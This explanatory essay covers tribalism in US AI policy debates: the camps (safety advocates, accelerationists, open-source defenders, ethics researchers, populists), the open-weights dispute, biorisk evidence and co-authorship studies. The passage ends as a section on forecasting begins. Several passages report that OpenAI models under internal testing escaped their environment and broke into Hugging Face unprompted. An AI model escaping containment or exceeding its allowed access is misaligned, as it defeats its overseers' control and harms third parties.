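# Tribalism in AI policy debates and its effect on compromise

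## Who are the camps in AI policy, and what would make them tribal?

Tribalism in AI policy means judging proposals, evidence or people by the group they come from rather than on their merits, in disputes over how governments should treat artificial intelligence (AI). These disputes concern safety tests for new models, exports of computer chips, the building of data centres, and who is responsible for harm caused by AI systems. In the United States, where Congress, the White House and the states have all tried to set the rules, people on several sides complain that the debate has become a contest between teams. The complaint dates back to at least 2023. That year, an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest models for six months drew over 30,000 signatures and considerable anger. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) took the episode as evidence of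 a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present effects on society and people worried about its future dangers. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer that began as a talk for journalists, likens much AI commentary to sports fandom.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build such models are called frontier labs. Most of these companies keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that it learned in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. People often call such models "open source", but they use the term loosely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases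 and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

In the United States, preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In AI policy, it usually means replacing the states' AI laws with one national rule, or with none. Several camps now have their own super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

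### The camps

A camp is a loose group of people and organisations that usually take the same side. Camps have no formal membership, and most have bitter internal quarrels.

AI safety advocates prioritize preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it, and want binding rules for frontier labs. Justen traces the camp to a 1990s mailing list where Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued for creating superhuman machine intelligence as fast as possible. Yudkowsky has since become a leading voice for stopping its development altogether. Much of the camp's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risk since 2016. It also funds Justen's employer, as Justen discloses. The camp is divided over Anthropic, a frontier lab that seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly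 because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Some safety advocates see Anthropic as the cautious developer the field needs, while others consider it hypocritical.

Accelerationists want AI developed fast and with little regulation. Their best-known movement is e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", which appeared online in late 2022. Fewer people use that label now than in 2024, by Justen's account, and the movement's outlook has passed to the "tech right", the part of Silicon Valley that moved towards Donald Trump. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is its most visible figure. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide that the Higher Ground Institute updated after the November midterm elections, the tech right believes that AI means abundance, that regulation entrenches the incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should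 preempt state laws.

The open-source camp consists of developers, researchers and companies who defend the free release of models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, has long advocated for it. In July 2026, thirty-two companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia and Meta, sent a letter to American policymakers supporting open weights. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that open weights sustain competition, free users from dependence on one supplier and give defenders against cyberattacks tools as good as the attackers'. They also conceded "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. Some supporters have noncommercial reasons. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, defends open weights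 on the grounds that activists under authoritarian governments need them.

AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI systems already do, above all through bias and discrimination, and want companies held accountable for it. Timnit Gebru, who researched bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020, is a leading member of this camp. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) contrasts safety advocates, who treat the alignment of AI with human ends as a problem of control, with ethics researchers, who treat it as a problem of justice.

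Populists of the left and the right distrust the companies more than the technology. On the left, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, wants to make the industry's donations a liability for any politician who takes them. In the September 2026 edition of the field guide *The AI Factions*, Gage observes that the other factions start from what AI is, while this one starts from who holds power. Many of its members press for a moratorium on new data centres. On the right, Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, speaks for a part of the president's base that fears for jobs, children and religious life. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls such people the Skeptics and counts them as one of three AI camps among conservatives. Their influence is uncertain. A source told Axios for *AI scrambles the political map*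 (2026) that nobody in Humans First, a group claiming to represent that base, has any influence in the White House.

In Gage's scheme, pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. They have no manifesto, though the closest thing to one may be the argument by Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a transformative but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Justen declines to call people who hold that view a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it.

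Some people move between camps or share views with more than one. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, reportedly once organised a reading group for LessWrong, the forum that grew around Yudkowsky's writing. By 2026, he and Anna Brockman were among the largest donors to the tech right's super PAC. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that AI could soon help people carry out biological attacks. But in Anthropic's statement during the July dispute, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever having sought a ban. A safety advocate can favour open weights, at least up to some level of capability, and signatories of the open-weights letter can acknowledge the danger that safety advocates warn about.

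### Two camps or six?

The simplest way to divide the debate is into two camps, the "doomers" who fear AI and the accelerationists who want more of it sooner. Prospect described the debate in roughly this way after Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security, is more detailed and suggests telling the factions apart by their vocabulary. Some describe AI's dangers in terms of safety, others ethics, and others security or economics. Gage lists six camps: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, "MAGA populists" and pragmatists.

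People in AI policy don't face the same opponents on every question, as they would if there were two camps, and this weakens the charge of tribalism. When the tech right tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the attempt alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Axios reports that the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus is looking for common ground on surveillance with libertarians on the right. Data centres split the labour movement because the building trades want the construction work. On these questions, people have been willing to side with political enemies when the policy suited them. But a shared dislike of Big Tech can also hold an alliance together, so these alliances are only limited evidence that people judge bills on their merits.

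The division into two camps persists mostly in campaign finance, where donors have to pick a candidate. The news outlet Transformer's campaign-finance tracker sorts AI super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage objects that the second label lumps together safety advocates, who courted both parties in 2026, and left populists, who mostly set out to defeat Republicans.

The list of six factions is also incomplete, because it omits the open-source camp, whose members are scattered across the others. Gage notes that Andreessen's firm uses "democratize AI" to mean deregulated open source, while Mozilla and the left populists use it to mean public ownership and access. The open-source camp is therefore a coalition around one question whose members may agree on little else, so any claim about what "open source people" think needs care.

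### What tribalism is, and what resembles it

Justen uses "tribe" for people who share core beliefs about AI, feel some camaraderie and have common institutions such as events, funders and forums. Several of the camps fit that definition. Tribalism means that a person's verdict on a proposal would change if the proposal stayed the same and only its author or supporters changed. Belonging to a tribe may make this more likely, but a tribe's members can still judge their opponents' proposals fairly.

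Three other things can set the same people against each other. They may disagree about facts that evidence could in principle settle, such as whether publishing a strong model's weights makes a serious cyberattack more likely. They may differ in values. Two people who accept the same estimates may still weigh a small chance of catastrophe differently against discrimination that is happening today, and more data will not settle their disagreement. Or they may have financial interests, which a firm can defend without any feelings about its opponents. A rule that burdens open models helps companies that sell closed ones, while Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model.

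The quarrel over open weights in July 2026 involved all three. That month, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face without any employee's direction. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many saw this as a preview of what would follow once open models, widely thought to be three to six months behind, caught up. Hugging Face drew nearly the opposite lesson, having detected the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model after a closed model refused to help. Both inferences are reasonable, and a person could hold both, because the first concerns what attackers will be able to do and the second concerns what defenders need.

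Material interests explain some of the positions in this debate, but not all. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that closed labs stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. It also reported that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warned of regulatory capture, meaning the result could be rules that protect the largest firms from competitors. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. All three companies depend on selling access to closed models, so their business models alone would not have predicted that OpenAI and Google would sign.

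### Four signs

Four signs suggest that someone may be judging by group, which nobody can observe directly. Each sign has at least one innocent explanation.

1. **Opinions on logically separate questions line up.** Safety advocates tend to favour both regulation at home and strict limits on selling advanced chips to China; the tech right tends to oppose both. Nothing in logic joins the two questions, since one could think domestic rules pointless and still want to keep chips from a rival. Researchers call the process by which such bundles form around groups *sorting*. But a shared premise can also produce the bundle. Someone who expects AI to become dangerously powerful within a few years has a reason for both policies, and no need of a group to supply them. The suspicious cases are those in which no common premise can be found.

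2. **People judge the same proposal differently according to its author.** A rule requiring tests before release might strike a reader as prudence when an independent scientist proposes it and as a grab for the market when Anthropic does. Here the innocent explanation is a strong one, because authorship is information. Few people can check every clause of a bill, and a proposer's interests are a fair guide to where the traps may lie. Words add to the trouble. Gage lists four meanings of "safety", from the prevention of extinction to child protection, so two readers may not even have the same proposal in mind. Still, if the author's name is only a clue, it should count for less once the reader has studied the full text. Where it counts for just as much, loyalty or enmity is the likelier cause.

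3. **Hostility exceeds the disagreement.** Andreessen's manifesto, as Prospect quotes it, charged people concerned with such things as "risk management" and "tech ethics" with a nihilistic wish for "more suffering and death". In the dispute between ethics researchers and safety advocates, too, argument has sometimes ended in what *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes as personal and highly public confrontations. Yet it is hard to say how much anger is too much when the stakes may be very large. A person who sincerely believes that a company's work could kill everyone, or that delay will cost millions of lives, is not being tribal merely by being furious. Anger can also be a tactic. Guardrails Alliance openly says that its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic", which is a plan for winning elections, whatever its members feel.

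4. **The sides refuse a deal that both prefer to no deal.** Suppose that safety advocates and the tech right would each rather have a federal law combining mandatory tests with preemption than have no law, and that they reject it all the same because the other side would share the credit. That would be the costliest sign of the four, and it is the hardest to establish, since negotiators hide what they would accept. They may be holding out for better terms after an election, or doubt that the other side will keep its word. Sometimes the supposed common ground is smaller than it looks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) put the two companies on the same side of the July dispute, and Anthropic's absence from the letter could therefore pass for spite. But the text that Microsoft posted went beyond bans. It also warned against "sweeping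 restrictions" on techniques such as distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, and Anthropic wants action against distillation on an industrial scale because it fears that foreign developers have copied its models in that way. It had a reason of substance not to sign.

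## How did AI safety advocates and open-source developers become opponents?

The dispute began in 2019 as an argument about publication habits, and few people in it had fixed positions. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release it in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited fear of "malicious applications" and offered a much smaller version as an experiment in responsible disclosure. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. The teaching and research group fast.ai, which Jeremy Howard co-founded, published the opposite case in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), though the writer was "not ready to claim" to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

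OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019. It wanted the staged release to serve as a test case for later developers. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had by then found no attempts at malicious use. Several teams had also built their own copies, which led some researchers to call the withholding moot. Cautious readers could conclude that the delay had done little harm, while sceptics could conclude that the danger had been imaginary.

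In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Hobbyists soon ran the models on laptops, and a Stanford team tuned the smallest one into a passable chatbot for less than $600. Developers outside the big companies now had a capable model they could study and modify. Safety advocates saw that leaked weights could not be recalled. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak and the misuse it might allow. Meta still released Llama 2 in July for almost anyone to download, including commercial users.

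### The licensing paper and Howard's reply

On 6 July 2023, twelve days before Llama 2 came out, two dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes published "Frontier AI Regulation". They argued that a frontier model might acquire unforeseen dangerous abilities, that its developer might be unable to prevent misuse, and that such abilities would spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Under a licensing rule, a company would need official approval to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to train one. Approval that depends on continued supervision is hard to combine with open weights, because a developer cannot supervise a model once others have downloaded it.

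Howard (2023) answered four days later in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee can therefore let the public have only a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, those insiders will have far more power than the public. Everyone who wants power will then try to get a full model by theft, by bribery or by spending the $100 million or so that Howard thought it would cost to train one. Others will seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control access. Since ordinary computers can be linked together to train models, Howard argues, real enforcement would require surveillance of everyone's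 machines. On this view, licensing produces the concentration of power that would make advanced AI dangerous.

Howard preferred to regulate uses of AI, through rules for high-risk applications such as medicine, disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for places such as chemical laboratories. He also held that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model harms nobody until someone uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, which challenges that claim. The claim may still technically hold, since testing is a kind of use, but a rule that took effect only at deployment would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

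The essay was also combative. Howard connected the wish for control with "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster, and with the historical movement against the Enlightenment. The essay reached readers well beyond software developers. In *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), the economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay as a reminder of "basic truths".

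### The opposition organises

At the start of 2023, e/acc consisted mostly of pseudonymous accounts trading jokes and slogans, but it gained powerful supporters during the year. In June, Marc Andreessen published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", which urged governments to let open-source AI spread freely. It compared companies that ask for AI regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere believers campaigned for it. In October, he published a manifesto which claimed that any slowing of AI would cause preventable deaths and listed e/acc's leading accounts among its "patron saints".

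Some in civil society also defended openness. That same October, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla drafted an open letter arguing that openness was the antidote to AI's dangers. More than 1,800 people signed it, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*. Like Howard, they worried about the concentration of power. Safety advocates who wanted to restrict access to model weights therefore faced at least two groups of opponents, only one of which wanted faster AI development.

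### The evidence on biological weapons

Much of the case for restricting open models came to rest on biological risk. In the autumn of 2023, "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models", a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concluded that some models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. A pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, then checked every citation in the paper about biological risk and published the results as *Propaganda or Science*.

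1a3orn set two tests. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model supplies information that people can't easily get from textbooks or the internet. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the real obstacle is growing a pathogen in quantity or obtaining DNA, a model that answers questions removes little of the difficulty. 1a3orn compared this to atomic bombs, for which governments control refined uranium but not physics textbooks.

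The citations were weak by these tests. OpenAI's documentation reported that GPT-4 could re-engineer some biochemical compounds, but anyone could already find those compounds online. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours and judged that the risk was small but could become real within two or three years, but it published none of the underlying data. Another paper called it an open question whether chatbots taught such things better than search engines did. Most of the remaining citations traced back to one classroom exercise, in which students spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The exercise had no control group of students who used only a search engine.

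The post also accused Open Philanthropy, which had funded almost all the papers that 1a3orn thought were bad, of paying for studies that would reach the same result whatever the facts were. Judging research by who funded it can signal tribalism, but 1a3orn read the papers before making this accusation.

Some of the people under attack took the criticism well. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that some AI researchers had shared the post. Researchers who had run a later experiment, also without a control group, agreed in a forum discussion that their results did not show that existing open models made non-experts significantly more dangerous. They stood by their main claim about future models, which 1a3orn had not refuted. The two or three years in Anthropic's forecast have since passed, and *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa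 and Gonzalez's June 2026 essay defending open science, accepts that models' capacity to help with biological weapons appears to grow with each generation. How much this matters depends on who gets the help, since a lone attacker without training starts with far less expertise than a professional biologist. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes this the central question.

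Meanwhile, the blocker principle has found support among the labs. In June 2026, as Robert Hart reported for The Verge, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman jointly asked Congress for rules on companies that sell synthetic genetic material. Such rules would hinder a would-be attacker regardless of which model he used, without burdening open-source developers.

### Did safety advocates create their own opposition?

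Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought safety advocates had brought some of the hostility on themselves. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called their community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tended to act in ways that increased their power more than most advocacy groups did, for instance by raising money, courting governments and keeping model weights from release, not that they were selfish. Outsiders cannot check motives, so they judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power and resist accordingly. Ngo saw an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI as one result, and he thought the open-source debate showed "us vs them" thinking more clearly than any other.

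In the discussion under the post, Ngo argued that safety advocates' hostility to open source had played a significant part in turning e/acc from a scattering of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. He thought it was perhaps the biggest single cause, since a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. He mentioned e/acc flags that dared the government to "come and take" people's graphics processors. He also said he knew libertarians, too mature for internet memes, who had been pushed towards the movement by shared opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. When a commenter asked for more evidence, Ngo said he could think of none that he could show and was relying on his impressions as someone with friends in both communities.

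That commenter doubted the whole story, arguing that people who passionately want AI as soon as possible already have a reason to fight regulation and would have organised against the first serious proposal whether or not it affected open source.

In a separate forum exchange, one participant cited Howard as someone whom safety advocates had needlessly alienated by failing to appreciate his arguments. Another participant, a lead author on "Frontier AI Regulation", disagreed, writing that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points and that several of its contributors had published on the danger of concentrated power. In the lead author's view, Howard objected to requiring developers to get approval at all, and a politer paper would not have changed that. At a seminar, the paper's defenders had asked Howard whether he would still favour openness if some AI system turned out to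 be more like an atomic bomb than like the vote, and he answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. The first participant replied that centralisation was the whole question for Howard, so one page of acknowledgement was bound to look like neglect.

These accounts imply different predictions. If Ngo is right, organised opposition should appear after proposals to restrict open models, attract people who had not been interested in speeding up AI, and weaken when safety advocates leave open models alone. If his critic is right, a proposal that spares open models should meet just as much resistance. If the licensing paper's author is right about Howard, Howard's objection should be older than the paper.

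On 30 May 2023, five weeks before the paper appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had already argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. The tolerant fast.ai essay of 2019 does not contradict this, because it concerned one company's decision about its own model, while the question in 2023 was whether the law should decide for everybody.

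But Howard's case is little evidence for or against Ngo's main claim, which was about people who would otherwise have stayed out of the fight. The timing fits that claim, since Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, before Andreessen's essay in June and well before the manifesto. The timing also fits the view of Ngo's critic. ChatGPT had appeared only six months before Altman's request, and investors were putting billions of dollars into AI companies, so venture capitalists had acquired something to defend just as others began proposing to regulate it. Only a safety proposal that left open models alone could distinguish between the two explanations, and California's second attempt at a safety law comes closest.

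A later reviewer of Ngo's post argued that American society is so thoroughly sorted into political camps that any issue polarises once enough voters notice it, and that AI safety advocates could have done little about that. This may be true of AI policy in general, but it explains the open-source dispute poorly, because the two sides have never divided along party lines. The defenders of open weights include both Trump's adviser David Sacks and the left-leaning Mozilla.

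The evidence supports a weaker claim than Ngo's, that the licensing proposals gave a common target to several groups who disliked them for different reasons. Nobody has shown that accelerationists would have stayed disorganised without the proposals. Ngo's practical advice doesn't depend on whether they would have. He suggested that advocates who expect catastrophe to come from large companies or governments should ignore open source, because the small gain in safety was not worth making enemies. The licensing paper's author also saw a drawback to avoiding enemies, which is that researchers who try to offend nobody end up misrepresenting what they believe.

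### The Carnegie statement

In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace brought people from several sides of the debate to the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy, for several days of structured discussion. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) came out of that meeting and was published in July with eighteen signatories. They included Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also signed, as did Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the paper whose citations 1a3orn had criticised in detail.

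They agreed on seven points, and each side gave something up. The defenders of openness accepted that some models, mostly future ones, could be dangerous enough to justify "precautionary friction", such as a staged release that begins with a small circle of users. The more cautious signatories accepted that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. All of them thought that decisions should depend on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with search engines and other tools. This is close to 1a3orn's principle of substitution. The remaining points were less contentious:

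- Openness has many degrees and does not come down to weights alone.
- Releasing weights tends to magnify both the benefits and the harms of a model.
- Decisions about release involve value judgements, which developers should explain.
- Open models differ from open-source software in the strict sense.

The eighteen signatories declared in their opening point that it was "no longer accurate or productive" to speak of rigid pro-open and anti-open camps. This described the signatories themselves fairly, but they signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, and Howard, Andreessen and Yudkowsky were not among them. They also agreed mainly on how to conduct the argument. They had not settled where to draw the line for a particular model, and their statement listed seventeen open questions, beginning with how much the release of weights matters at all. It came out while the fight over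 SB 1047 was nearing its peak.

Two years later, others were still trying to get past the same division. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* sought a middle path for open-weight models. In June, Asawa and Gonzalez complained that the AI community was splitting between those who feared a few labs holding all the power and those who feared powerful open models spreading without oversight. They considered both fears legitimate and proposed publicly backed research institutions with access to frontier models, so that governments would not have to rely on the companies they regulate for advice.

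### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

By then, China had changed the politics of open models. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had released open models that competed with OpenAI's o1. Altman said the same month that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made it federal policy to encourage open-weight models, partly because American models could become global standards if they were widely used. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models. In August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first open language models since GPT-2. Meanwhile, Meta, a leading champion of openness in 2023, was becoming more guarded, and Zuckerberg wrote that summer that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

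Attackers have used both open and closed models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that obtained its commands from an open-weight model made by Alibaba, and linked the malware to Russian state hackers. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to carry out much of an espionage campaign. The main difference is that Anthropic could ban the accounts, whereas nobody can switch off a model that attackers have downloaded.

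The capability gap between open and closed models is also small. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders some extra months, and American restrictions on American open models would not limit the Chinese ones. American firms also depend on Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Kimi model from Moonshot.

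Kimi K3 arrived in mid-July 2026 and beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks used the result to warn against controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". By contrast, Dean Ball, who had been the main drafter of the Action Plan before joining OpenAI as head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* recounts. He argued that if the best models are free, private investors have little reason to pay for the next one, and the state will have to provide it.

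Many of the replies were about Ball's employer. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quoted a user who took the post as a demand that Altman own everything. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a friendlier commentary, said Ball personally supported open models "but now works at OpenAI", and warned that many prominent voices had reasons to play down the best open models. Ball's point was that free models would discourage investment, and his job is not evidence for or against that. OpenAI itself signed the industry's letter defending open weights within about a week.

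That letter shows how quickly the open-source camp can now mobilise. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the shock of Kimi K3, while Columbia IGP also connects it with the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories on 24 July. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, among them Andreessen's firm, Mozilla and EleutherAI. This time the immediate threat came from US officials, who were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, rather than from safety advocates. This supports part of Ngo's theory, since a threatened restriction again brought together people who otherwise disagree. It also suggests they would have organised against such a threat whoever made it.

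Anthropic still drew some of the anger, although Amodei opposed the ban and agreed with much of the letter. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's statement, he argued that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence took years. He wanted mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release to settle such questions. Axios judged that in this quarrel "style and posture matter just as much as policy". The sides also shifted from day to day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that on 28 July Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed a call for tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

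Federal policy has so far favoured openness. On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that it covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities but excluded American open-weight models, at least until they made a comparable leap. In October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) found no blanket ban on Chinese models either, but described narrower measures such as limits on government purchases. That same month, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights so that American developers could compete with the Chinese labs. A ban was still under discussion in November, when Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers's *Where the Weight Lies*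 (2026) considered what one would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

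## How much of the quarrel is real disagreement?

If people judge AI policy by what their group thinks, their opinions on separate questions should line up more closely than any shared premise can explain. The divide between AI ethics and AI safety researchers is a good place to look for this pattern. Scholars have catalogued the arguments on both sides and measured how rarely the two communities work together.

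### Ethics and safety researchers

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the popular picture of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety is a caricature. In that picture, an ethics researcher cares about harms such as biased hiring software, blames them on social inequality, dismisses the excitement about AI as hype and rejects effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with the available resources. The caricatured safety researcher cares about human extinction, treats it as a technical problem, believes the excitement and draws inspiration from effective altruism. Real people mix these views. They also differ on questions that don't fit neatly on either side, such as whether anyone can quantify intelligence or whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic. The political left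 and right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

Bristow and colleagues do find real differences, and one of the deepest is about probability. Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. That estimate shapes their views on how urgent the problem is, how much money it deserves and which regulations would be proportionate. Someone who thinks rogue AI is a fantasy will conclude that the money spent on preventing it is wasted, so the way these opinions cluster can be partly explained without tribalism.

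The difference in values is harder to explain in this way. Safety research mostly expresses utilitarian values, which count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics research gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Neither set of values follows from an estimate of the chance of rogue AI. An egalitarian could expect rogue AI and fear that the poor would suffer first, and a utilitarian could think rogue AI impossible. Training may explain part of the difference, since ethics research grew out of work on algorithmic fairness and the social study of science, while safety research has roots in control theory. But people also choose fields that suit their values, so the correlation does not show that the fields shaped those values.

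The insults are the least logical part of the quarrel. Bristow and colleagues found some people calling discrimination a "pet issue" and others tracing all of AI safety to eugenics, but neither charge follows from believing or disbelieving in rogue AI. They think the media overstate the conflict, but they judged the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and did not thank any of their helpers by name.

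### The distraction complaint

Many ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts regulators, academics and funders from harms that are already happening. They add that such talk helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and letting them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules on present ones. Some safety researchers deny that the two causes compete for resources. Others say that working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

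Evidence can settle part of the quarrel. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more overall.

The result is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias. It is much weaker evidence about foundations and legislatures, because they have to divide limited money and time between issues, while a survey respondent can worry about one risk without worrying less about another. An ethics researcher could therefore accept the experiment and still argue that safety research takes money from work on discrimination. Continuing to make the claim about the public without answering the evidence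 would look more tribal.

### Do the two communities work together?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured the distance between the AI safety and ethics communities by the vocabulary of their papers. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one term from their lists of safety and ethics vocabulary and that a language model also classified as relevant. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. About 45% of these papers used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% both.

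Roytburg and Miller then mapped the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined members of the same community. If two groups of roughly equal size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. Longer chains of co-authors also connected the communities less often than chance would predict. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels.

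The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled researchers according to their papers, so co-authors both receive their shared paper's score, which pushes them towards the same label. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. Also, 51% of the researchers in the network had used terms from both lists across their work, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

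The study also describes the links between the communities as fragile, because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when the ethics and safety labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the communities.

Co-authorship is a poor measure of hostility. Cardiologists and dermatologists presumably write few papers together, but people don't think of them as tribes. The separation can still let misunderstandings last, since people who seldom work together have fewer chances to correct each other.

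### Two months of organised argument

If misunderstanding were the main problem, informed opponents who spent enough time together should come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested this twice with people who disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI.

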